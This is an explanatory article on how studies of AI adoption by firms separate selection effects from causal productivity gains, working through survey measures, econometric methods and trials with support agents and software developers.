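# Separating selection effects from causal gains in evidence on AI adoption by firms

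## Why firms that adopt AI are hard to compare with firms that do not

Studies of artificial intelligence and productivity try to estimate how much more firms and workers produce because they use AI. For firms, they usually measure labour productivity, which is sales or value added per worker or per hour. Some instead use total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. AI here covers both older software that predicts or classifies and generative tools, such as ChatGPT, that write text and code.

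Surveys often find that firms using AI are more productive than firms that don't. This difference would measure AI's effect if firms had been assigned AI at random, but firms choose whether to adopt it, and early adopters tend to be firms that were already ahead. To measure the effect, researchers need to know how the same firm would have done over the same period without AI, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe this, so researchers approximate it using other firms or the firm's own past, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on how close that approximation is.

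An adopter is a firm or worker that a study records as using AI. Studies record AI use in very different ways, so the same firm can count as an adopter in one study and a non-adopter in another.

### Who adopts

The most obvious difference between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not is size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among all American businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census figure of 35.3% in late March for businesses with 250 or more employees. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in Britain rises from 24% in firms with fewer than ten employees to 44% in those with 250 or more. Large firms also tend to produce more per worker for reasons unrelated to AI. They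 spread the cost of machinery and specialists over more output, and they can usually borrow on better terms.

Adopters are also more productive. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average 69% of the firms used AI, and larger, more productive and better-paying firms used it more, even though 89% of the executives saw no effect of AI on labour productivity over the previous three years. A firm that is more productive than others this year will probably be more productive next year too, whether or not it adopts AI.

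Older firms used AI less in the same survey. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, explain that young firms have fewer old computer systems to work around and can reorganise more easily. This flexibility also helps young firms take up other new methods, so some of their growth would have happened without AI.

Research spending is one of the strongest predictors of AI adoption in Germany. Czarnitzki and colleagues used the German innovation survey for 2019 to 2025 to relate adoption to each firm's traits in the previous period. Compared with firms that did no research, those that did it continuously were about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those that did it occasionally were about 11 points more likely. Research pays off with a delay, so some of its returns may appear around the time a firm adopts AI and be mistaken for gains from AI.

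Management quality is harder to observe because company accounts don't record it. Coyle and colleagues used an official British survey that scores firms on their answers to 23 questions about how they set targets, solve problems, and promote or retrain staff. Firms with higher scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023, after controlling for size, industry, age, region and productivity. They also tend to have higher turnover and profitability. Well-run firms would therefore have outperformed badly run ones in 2023 even if none of them had used AI.

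All of this makes AI look better than it is, but some firms adopt AI because they are in trouble, which makes it look worse. The German firms in Czarnitzki and colleagues' regressions were more likely to adopt when new competitors threatened their market, and the paper also cites evidence that firms with unfilled high-skill vacancies adopt more. In one of the 44 firm-level studies reviewed in Castellacci (2026), *From the firm- to the application-level*, Italian firms with volatile cash flow were more likely to patent AI inventions. A firm that adopts AI while losing customers to a rival may end up behind its peers and still be better off than it would have been without AI.

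### Splitting the gap

A line of algebra keeps these things apart. Let Y₁ be a firm's productivity with AI and Y₀ its productivity without, and let E[ ] stand for an average. The raw gap between the two groups is then

E[Y₁ | adopters] − E[Y₀ | non-adopters] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | adopters] + (E[Y₀ | adopters] − E[Y₀ | non-adopters])

The first term on the right is the average causal gain among firms that adopted AI. The bracketed term is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even without AI. Both averages on the left can be calculated from data, but both terms on the right depend on the adopters' Y₀, which nobody can observe.

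An example with invented figures shows how much selection can affect the comparison. It tracks value added per worker, in thousands of euros, at 100 firms that start using AI in 2023 and 100 that never do.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that start using AI in 2023 | 110 | 120 | 132 |
| Firms that never use it | 93 | 100 | 108 |
| Gap | 17 | 20 | 24 |

A survey taken in 2025 would show adopters at 132 and non-adopters at 108, a lead of 24, or 22%. But adopters were already 20 ahead in 2022, before any of them had AI. If they would have gained 8 without AI, the same as non-adopters, they would have reached 128. Under that assumption, AI raised their 2025 figure by 4, or about 3%, and the other 20 of the lead is selection bias.

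Even the estimated gain of 4 is uncertain. If both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without AI, the adopters would have matched the non-adopters' 8% growth and gone from 120 to 129.6. The gain from AI would then be 2.4, a little under 2%. The gap between the groups had also widened by 3 in the three years from 2019, before any firm adopted AI, perhaps because better-managed firms pull further ahead over time. If it would have widened by another 3 without AI, AI added 1. The table can't show which of the three estimates is right, because each depends on an assumption about how the adopters would have grown without AI.

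When struggling firms are the ones that adopt AI, selection bias can be negative. For example, adopters might stand at 96 in 2025 when they would have fallen to 90 without AI, while non-adopters stand at 108. The raw gap is then minus 12, which is the sum of an AI effect of plus 6 and a selection bias of minus 18.

### Four ways to stand in for the missing comparison

If a lottery decides which firms get AI, the firms with and without it will be alike on average in size, managers and prospects, so the selection term is zero apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The researcher still has to assume that nobody switched groups, that one group did not drop out faster than the other, and that neither the tool nor its benefits spread from one group to the other. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school describes a study in which Cao Xinyu and colleagues divided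 171 sales employees into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an AI tool, the second could not, and the third could choose. The tool matched humans in turning prospects into customers and cut manual effort. Comparing the first two groups measures the tool's effect if employees were assigned to them at random. Comparing users with non-users in the third group would bring back the selection problem, because those employees chose for themselves.

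Conditions in a trial can still differ from those in ordinary work. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that researchers usually prompt participants to use AI on narrow, well-defined tasks and often train them. Workers outside a trial choose whether to use it, and may use it badly.

**Difference-in-differences** subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, as in the table. This removes any lead that stays constant. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed alike without AI. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before adoption, which they did not in the invented example. Passing the check is reassuring but does not prove that the assumption holds after adoption, since a firm may adopt AI in the same month that it hires a new chief executive.

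Firms also adopt AI at different dates, so late adopters can serve as comparisons for early ones. But the standard regression also makes the reverse comparison, using firms that already have AI as the baseline for firms just getting it. Suppose early adopters gain 2% in their first year and, as staff learn, a total of 6% by their second. Late adopters start in that second year and gain 2%. Ignoring all other growth, late adopters' productivity rises by 2 points that year and early adopters' by 4, so this comparison gives an effect of minus 2 points, even though AI helped every firm. This problem would disappear if early and late adopters got the same gain all at once, but that is unlikely with a tool people have to learn.

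Researchers can avoid distortion from uneven effects by comparing new adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted AI or never will. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a company that changed its rules on AI use branch by branch. They reran their estimates with a method by Sun and Abraham that excludes already-changed branches from the comparison group, and the results hardly changed. The method still assumes parallel trends, meaning that outcomes across branches would have moved in parallel without the rule changes.

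An instrument is something that shifts adoption but affects productivity only through adoption. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, used firms' earlier hiring links to universities strong in AI. These links make it easier to recruit AI specialists, and firms formed them before they had AI in mind. Researchers can then compare firms by their links instead of by whether they chose to adopt AI. This method assumes that the links affect productivity only through adoption, which no test can fully confirm. Universities strong in AI probably train good software engineers of every kind, and if linked firms hired those too, the estimate would count their work as a gain from AI.

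Researchers can match each adopter with a non-adopter that has the same recorded traits, or control for those traits in a regression. These methods work if the records cover everything that drives both adoption and productivity, and if every kind of adopter has some counterpart that did not adopt. The first condition easily fails, since few datasets have anything like the British management scores.

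Castellacci reports a French study by Calvino and Fontanelli in which the productivity advantage of firms that bought AI disappeared after controls for selection, but that of firms that developed their own remained. Developing AI may have raised these firms' productivity, or firms able to develop it may have strengths that surveys don't measure. Controlling for firms' current size can remove part of AI's effect because, as Czarnitzki and colleagues point out, AI may itself make firms grow by lowering the cost of new products. Measuring size before adoption avoids this problem.

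### Whose gain an estimate describes

Even an estimate free of selection bias applies only to particular firms. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 20 would adopt AI without a subsidy and gain 5% each, 30 would adopt only with a subsidy and gain 2% each, and the other 50 would gain nothing from adopting. Without a subsidy, the average gain among adopters is 5%, but it would be 1.6% if all 100 firms adopted.

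Suppose a researcher now offers the subsidy by lottery. Take-up, the share of firms that use the tool, is 50% among firms offered the subsidy and 20% among the rest, and average productivity is 0.6% higher in the offered group. Dividing 0.6 by the 30-point difference in take-up gives 2%. This is the complier effect, the gain among firms whose behaviour the offer changed. It leaves out the twenty enthusiasts, who would have used AI anyway, and the fifty firms that never would. Instruments yield the same kind of effect. A study that uses university links as an instrument, for example, can only measure the gain among firms that adopted because of the link.

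All three numbers are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for another can be wrong by a factor of three. In this example, the firms that gain most adopt first, a pattern economists call selection on gains. Where it holds, results from early adopters overstate what later ones can expect. It need not hold, because non-adopters may have as much to gain as early adopters if biased beliefs about AI, which CUHK Business School's account mentions among workers, keep people from using a helpful tool. The effect on all firms is the hardest of the three to estimate because it includes firms that see no use for AI. In Coyle and colleagues' British sample, half the respondents said the technology did not apply to their business.

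### What counts as adoption

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not requires knowing which firms use it. In a review of the available data, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that many differences between studies begin with how they identify these firms. Datasets may cover the invention of AI or its use, work done in-house or bought in, and real activity or investors' beliefs about it. Yotzov and colleagues found that recent estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold.

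Measured AI adoption can depend heavily on how a survey words its question. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, although the firms had not changed. The main European survey names eight AI technologies and asks about use for any purpose, and European firms report any-purpose use about five times as often as use in production. In a study that follows firms over time, a company that had used AI in marketing all along would be counted as a new adopter in November 2025, without any change in its business.

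Measured adoption also depends on who answers the survey. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares American surveys of firms, workers and executives. According to TechInformed, its reasons for their different results include how substantial the use has to be, what the respondent knows, and the wish to give a respectable answer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. Bonney and colleagues also report that workers can use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and workers at firms that have adopted it may not use it. If many workers at the comparison firms already use AI, those firms have had some of the treatment, which pulls the measured effect towards zero.

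Other researchers measure adoption without surveying firms. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of firms with at least one job posting that mentions AI rose from about 2% in 2018 to almost 6% at the end of 2025. Half of the top 1% of firms by number of postings had one, but few small firms did. This measure misses firms that buy a subscription without hiring anyone, and it leans towards the largest firms, whose lead is hardest to attribute to AI. Spending records lean towards smaller firms. Ramp reports in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that 46.6% of the businesses in its payment data pay for AI, but its customers are not a representative sample of all firms, and payments don't show whether staff use the tool.

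Yu and colleagues use a much stricter measure. They had a language model score the annual reports of the large companies in the S&P 500 on a five-point scale. In 2025 only 21% reached the top two levels, which require AI in production with expected financial results, or AI at the core of the business. Patents are a narrower measure still because, as Castellacci notes, they identify only firms that develop AI. Records from a single AI vendor cover only that vendor's customers.

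Usage logs record what people do with an AI tool, but Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) caution in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures built from chat logs differ in concept from what workers report about AI in their jobs. Gong and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, show how logs can mislead within a single company. They obtained the text and time of every query that staff at a large Chinese medical-device maker typed into its internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees in March 2025, and after a month 14.8% had tried it. Management then required 200 queries a month from everyone, with a fine for repeated failure. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once.

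The rollout was successful by number of users, but among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. A language model sorted the queries by content, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. Of all queries, 31% either repeated one the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

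From July the company cut the target to 100. Branches applied the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. Where the target fell, employees sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a drop of 30%, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales among sales staff rose by 7%. The sales figure comes from only eight branches, and the increase may be due as much to time no longer spent filling a quota as to better use of AI. Still, an analyst who measured adoption by query counts alone would have classed the branches on the old target as heavier adopters and found that they sold less.

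## An AI assistant introduced in stages at a customer-support centre

Customer-support centres record who took each chat, how long it lasted and often whether it solved the customer's problem, so researchers can measure output there more directly than in most office work. The best-known estimate of generative AI's effect on productivity comes from such a centre. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. A 2023 version of the paper gave 14%, so both figures are in circulation. The raw gap between agents who had the assistant and agents who never did was nearly three times the 15% estimate.

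The agents worked for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small American firms. Some were employees and others worked through outsourcing companies, and most of the agents were in the Philippines. Customers wrote in about payroll, taxes or accounts they couldn't open, and the system assigned each new chat to an available agent. A chat took about 40 minutes, and agents often handled several at once.

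The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The assistant's vendor trained the model further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent could see these suggestions, and could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

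After a pilot in August 2020, 1,636 agents got the assistant, mostly that autumn and winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people, who also had other full-time duties, taught these sessions. The support company had also budgeted for a fixed number of users. As a result, some members of a team had the assistant months before others. On average, 5% of a team's active members had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

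These bottlenecks had little to do with agents' ability, so the study provides some evidence about cause. But managers in each office decided who got the available slots. Employees of the AI company told the researchers that managers mainly tried to avoid sending a whole team to training at once, though managers may also have favoured their stronger agents.

### From 0.8 to 0.3

Agents who never got the assistant solved 1.7 problems an hour on average. Those who got it solved 2.5 an hour once they had it, but they had already been solving 2.0 before. So at least 0.3 of the raw gap of 0.8 is selection bias. The other 0.5 isn't all due to AI either, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this regression to find out how much of it is:

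y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

y_it is the number of problems that agent i solved per hour in month t. δ_t is a constant for each calendar month, which absorbs anything that affected all agents at once, such as tax season. α_i is a constant for each agent, so a strong agent's results count as a gain only if they beat that agent's earlier results. AI_it equals 1 in months when the agent has the assistant and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient, β, is the assistant's estimated effect. X_it is the agent's months of experience, and ε_it is what the other terms don't explain.

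Adding these terms shrinks the estimate. The percentages below are relative to 1.97, the average number of problems solved per hour before the assistant was introduced.

| Comparison | Extra problems solved per hour | Share of 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant against agents who never had it | 0.8 | 41% |
| Allowing for month, location and the first group's earlier lead | 0.47 | 23.9% |
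| Each agent against their own earlier months | 0.37 | 18.8% |
| The same, with experience held fixed | 0.30 | 15.2% |

The second row removes the average lead that the group had before the assistant came, but the group's members also changed over time. Turnover in support centres is very high, and when an agent with the assistant left, the company gave the slot to someone new. If weaker agents tended to leave sooner, the group's average would have risen without anyone improving. Comparing each agent with their own past removes that effect.

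The last step matters because new agents improve quickly even without AI. Agents who never got the assistant solved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 an hour after eight to ten months. An agent who got it in their third month would have improved over the next three months without it.

Most of the remaining gain comes from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled 0.37 more chats an hour. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

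The 15% estimate is also based on fewer people than the headline number suggests, because some subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats solved the problem. The regression uses 12,295 monthly records from about 2,160 agents and counts each agent's month equally, however many chats they handled. Weighting by chats reduces the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.25 extra problems solved an hour, which is arguably closer to the gain for the company, since busy agents do more of its work.

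### What if managers picked agents who were about to improve?

If managers gave the assistant first to agents who were already improving, comparing agents with their own past would not remove the selection effect, because the parallel-trends assumption would fail.

An event study can reveal some of this. It replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each period before and after an agent got the assistant. If the chosen agents had already been improving faster than others, the estimates would drift in the periods before they got it. For chat length, the estimates for the ten weeks beforehand are within a minute of zero. In the week the assistant arrived, chats became 4.1 minutes shorter. Problems solved per hour jumped in the first month, rose slightly in the second and then held steady for the rest of the data. Managers may well have known who was improving, but that would be unlikely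 to produce a sudden change in the week of the training session.

The staggered start dates can also distort the standard regression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the estimate with four methods that avoid this and described the results as similar. The estimates range from 0.22 to 0.58 extra problems an hour, or 11% to 29%, and three are close to 0.5 or above. The lowest comes from a method by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille that, as first published, measures the effect only at the moment of switching. The standard regression would come out too low if gains grew with practice, but the event study shows most of the gain arriving in the first month, so growth with practice can't explain the whole gap between the standard regression and the higher estimates. On this evidence, 15% is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

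The researchers also used an instrument, the date on which the first person in each agent's team got the assistant. Managers could choose favourites within a team, but this date is the same for all its members. The new estimate was 0.55 extra problems solved an hour, nearly double the main estimate of 0.30. It should have been smaller if favouritism had inflated the main estimate.

Almost all of the increase comes from the share of problems solved, which rose by 7.4 points in this version and by 1.3 in the main one. The effect on chat length barely changed. The main estimate may be lower because managers gave early slots to struggling agents, but the effect on chat length should then have changed too. Another possible reason is that the instrument measures the gain only among agents whose start date depended on their team's (the compliers), who may have gained more than others.

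The instrument may also be flawed, because teams that started early could have changed in other ways at the same time, for example if an energetic manager was also rewriting procedures. Once a team had its first user, each member's chance of having the assistant rose by about 31 percentage points, so the method divides every improvement in early teams by 0.31, whatever its cause. If their share of solved problems had risen by 2 points for an unrelated reason, it would appear as an AI gain of more than 6 points. Such a change seems the most likely explanation for a jump in one measure and not the others, but the data can't confirm it.

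The pilot could have done much to separate selection from the assistant's effect, because the company gave the assistant to a random half of about 50 agents. But the researchers had no record of who was in the other half, so they compared the 22 pilot agents who got it with all agents who did not yet have it. They found 0.20 more problems solved per hour, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.37. This comparison is not randomised, because the company may have picked the pilot group for being keen or capable, even though the 22 were a random half of that group.

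### Who gained

Gains varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the assistant. With it, the bottom fifth solved 0.53 more problems an hour, a gain of 36%, while the top fifth gained almost nothing. Agents in their first month also gained more than experienced ones, solving 0.71 more problems an hour, compared with 0.03 more for those with over a year of experience. Among the best and most experienced agents, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell slightly.

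The assistant may not have caused all of the gain among the lowest-ranked agents. An agent can land in the bottom fifth because of a bad spell and would then recover without help. The researchers checked for this by plotting the raw figures for weak, middling and strong agents. If temporary highs and lows explained the result, strong agents should have declined as weak ones recovered, but all three groups improved after the assistant arrived. The estimate for first-month agents has a different weakness, because they have almost no earlier record to compare with.

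A support centre with many beginners could therefore expect a gain of much more than 15%, and one with experienced staff close to nothing. The researchers suggest that the assistant passes on the best agents' practices, which those agents already know. Consistent with this, the messages of weak and strong agents became more alike after the centre introduced the assistant.

Agents also differed in how many of the assistant's suggestions they followed, and the average was 38%. Productivity rose about 10% for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month, and over 20% for the fifth who followed the most. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gains, but agents chose how many to follow, and those who benefited most had the most reason to follow them. The study can't rule out this selection on gains.

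The evidence on staff turnover is weaker still. Agents with the assistant were about 9 percentage points less likely to leave in a given month. But people leave a job only once, so the same agent's turnover can't be compared before and after getting the assistant, and the company may have given access to agents it expected to stay.

### When the assistant went down

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours, and these outages can be used to test whether agents had learned from it. On 10 September 2020 an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100%. If agents were only copying suggestions, they should have gone back to their old speed during an outage.

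Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used the assistant for only a few weeks handled chats during outages of the assistant not much faster than before they got it. From about the sixth week, these chats were mostly 3 to 9 minutes shorter than before they got it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions early on, but was not clear among those who had followed few.

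The outage evidence is the least reliable in the study. Outages are rare, so the estimates vary a lot from week to week, and customers who write in during an outage may have different problems from those who write in at other times. The event study behind the result also shows a trend before adoption, which the main event study does not. Among the agents who followed the most suggestions, chats had already become 3 to 4 minutes shorter over the ten weeks before they got the assistant. Some of the apparent learning from AI may therefore be improvement that was already under way.

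### What one company can show

The study provides strong evidence that this assistant made these agents faster, but less evidence about what the company gained. The researchers calculate that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work, but they had no data on wages or on whether it hired fewer people. They also did not compare the gain with the cost of the assistant.

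The assistant may also have affected the agents who didn't have it. Because new chats went to whoever was free, agents who finished sooner may have taken work that others would have done. In quiet hours this would lower the measured output of agents without the assistant, so the gap between the groups would overstate the company's gain. If agents without the assistant picked up better habits from teammates who had it, the gap would understate the gain.

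The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, where agents already knew the answers, by 14% for less common ones, and by 11% for the rarest, where it had little training data. The company's products and its customers' questions were fairly stable. A centre whose products change every month might gain less, because a model trained on old chats could suggest outdated answers. The assistant used GPT-3, which was much weaker than current models, so the 15% gain doesn't measure the effect of tools companies can buy now.

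### Other customer-service studies

Later studies agree that AI makes support agents faster and usually helps newer or weaker ones most, but their estimates of the gains differ. The largest is a randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, and 2,895 of them, chosen at random, got an assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

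Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but whole chats became only 1.1% shorter, compared with 8.5% at the American company. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before. Chats shortened less at Alibaba even though its agents were all fairly new and new agents gained most in the American study. Suggestions about the opening of a chat couldn't do much to shorten Alibaba's chats, because they lasted under eight minutes, a chatbot had already dealt with some of the easier cases, agents often had to wait for sellers or for approval, and fixed rules limited the solutions they could offer.

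Agents used the suggestions in only 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of agents never used them. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of use, with the random offer as the instrument. They found that going from no use to use in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%, but this is a large extrapolation, since only 6% of the agents used the assistant in every chat.

Selection within the trial was unusual because agents with lower ratings and longer chats used the assistant more. A simple comparison of users with non-users could therefore have made the assistant look harmful.

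Weaker agents gained most in this trial too. Ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest initial ratings and fell by 0.28 points among the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best agents started spending more time in other chats and kept customers waiting.

The size of these effects is doubtful, though. The researchers ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks just before the trial, so each end of the ranking includes some who by chance had a bad or good month. Among bottom-fifth agents with the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and this rise of 0.80 is almost exactly the estimated effect. If the estimate is right, low-rated agents without the assistant didn't recover at all, which is hard to believe.

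At another company, Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied AI suggestions that the firm switched on for different agents at different times in 2021. Agents replied faster and customers' messages became more positive. The effect on reply times was about a third larger for agents with less than 190 days in the job than for others. The researchers treat the start dates as random because five agent characteristics were not statistically significant predictors of them. This is weaker evidence of random assignment than a documented lottery. Agents who worked only on chats started 29 days earlier than others on average, with a standard error of 17 days, so the test could have missed a real difference. All agents had the tool by the end, so the comparison relies on those who were still waiting for it.

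AI can also help agents between calls. Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial company that introduced, in stages, a tool that gave call-centre agents feedback on their performance and guided their training. Calls became 10% shorter, and newer agents gained more because they put customers on hold for less time. Because the benefit came through training, the result fits the idea that agents can learn from AI, and the evidence does not depend on rare outages.

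None of these studies combines documented random assignment with several months of data on how many problems agents solve. Aksoy and Ozguzel (2025), in *Can AI Help Remote Workers?*, registered a trial that would come closer. It randomly assigns a chat tool to 250 of 500 remote call-centre agents and tracks their performance for three months.

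## Randomised trials with software developers

At the American support centre, managers chose who got the assistant first, and the researchers had to show that those choices mattered little. Random assignment avoids this problem at the start of a trial. But in trials with software developers, some ignored the tool they were given and others refused to work without one, so their own choices affected the comparison.

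The largest trials tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of code while a developer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three of them, with 4,867 developers in all. Microsoft began one in September 2022 and the consulting firm Accenture began another in South-East Asia in July 2023. In the third, an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited its developers in September and October 2023. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt Copilot and later shared the data. Microsoft owns Copilot, and two of the paper's six authors work there.

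The main measure of output is the pull request, a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before it is added to the main program. Cui and colleagues estimate that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26%. The journal *Management Science* has since published their paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, with the same estimate and number of developers.

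### An invitation that many developers ignored

Microsoft picked about half of 1,746 staff at random and emailed them an invitation to sign up for Copilot. After two weeks, only 8.5% of those invited had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up to 42.5%, but by then people in the control group had heard of such tools and were asking for access. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a few weeks.

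Accenture also offered training and asked managers to encourage their teams. Take-up among invited developers levelled off at just over 60%. The manufacturer invited everyone within about six weeks, in random order, so its comparison depends on the short period when some teams had Copilot and others did not.

Because developers chose whether to accept the invitation, Cui and colleagues first compare everyone the company invited, whether or not they signed up, with those it did not invite. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others. Their use of Copilot averaged only about 18 percentage points higher over those weeks. Dividing 3.9% by this difference gives a gain of 22% for the compliers, the developers who used Copilot because they were invited.

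Dividing by take-up also magnifies the error due to chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that error, was 3.8 points for the effect of the invitation and 22 points for the effect of use. If take-up had been 90% instead of 18%, the division would have barely increased the standard error.

A manager who only wants to know what an invitation to use a coding assistant will do needs the effect of the invitation, which is smaller than the effect of use. Across Microsoft and Accenture, inviting developers raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Cui and colleagues warn against using this estimate as a forecast because developers have taken up coding assistants much more readily since the trials.

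They also can't tell whether the compliers gained more or less than other developers would have. They suggest that junior developers might be the most likely to read every company email and might also gain the most from Copilot. Alternatively, people who write little code might have the most time for such emails and gain the least.

### Why the 26% is imprecise

Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when take-up differed most between the groups, to make their estimates more precise. This produced the following estimates for weekly pull requests:

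| Company | Developers analysed | Gain from using Copilot | Standard error | Share of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | |

The combined figure weights each company's estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error. The manufacturer supplied three-fifths of the developers but gets only 6% of the weight, because everyone there got Copilot quickly. The combined estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so these trials are too imprecise to show whether developers gained more or less than the support agents did.

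Pull request counts are also very uneven. Before the trial, Microsoft developers completed 0.9 a week on average, and in most weeks a typical developer completed none. At Accenture the average was 0.13. Accenture's groups also differed by chance before the trial, when invited developers saved changes to their code about 40% more often than the others. Because the researchers compare each developer with their own past, this difference matters only if it was growing.

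If every week counts equally, the combined gain falls from 26% to 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. Microsoft's estimate falls from 27.4% to 10.5%. Weeks in which both groups use Copilot equally provide no evidence of its effect, so it makes sense to give more weight to weeks with a large difference in take-up. But if Copilot's effect changed over time, the 26% mostly reflects its effect in a few weeks in early 2023. Nobody registered an analysis plan before the trials, so readers can't check whether the researchers chose this weighting before they saw the results.

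The combined gain also depends on which trials are counted, falling from 26% to 21% when an earlier Accenture trial is included. Accenture started that trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, but records of who used Copilot are incomplete. Among the 204 developers who remained, Cui and colleagues estimate a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points.

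The three trials also allow a check on the methods researchers use when they can't randomise. Cui and colleagues ran a difference-in-differences regression on the same developers, ignoring who had been invited. It estimated gains of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer. Compared with the estimates based on random invitation, these were much lower at Microsoft and the manufacturer and much higher at Accenture. Chance could account for a good part of these differences, and the two methods may describe different developers. But the pattern does not support the idea that selection always inflates estimates of AI's benefits, or that one standard discount could correct for it.

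As with the support agents, newer staff seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, output rose by 27% to 39% among more recent hires and by 8% to 13% among the rest, depending on the measure, but chance could explain the difference. Evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests about 10% more often, while at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

Developers can also raise their pull request count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and more code may not lead to more finished software. A trial that measures time on tasks fixed in advance avoids the first problem.

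### Sixteen developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

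Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and the tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then but are far weaker than current ones.

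Because every developer worked both with and without AI, differences in speed between developers did not bias the comparison. Developers mostly followed the random assignment. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in average time was 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI tasks happened to be a little harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

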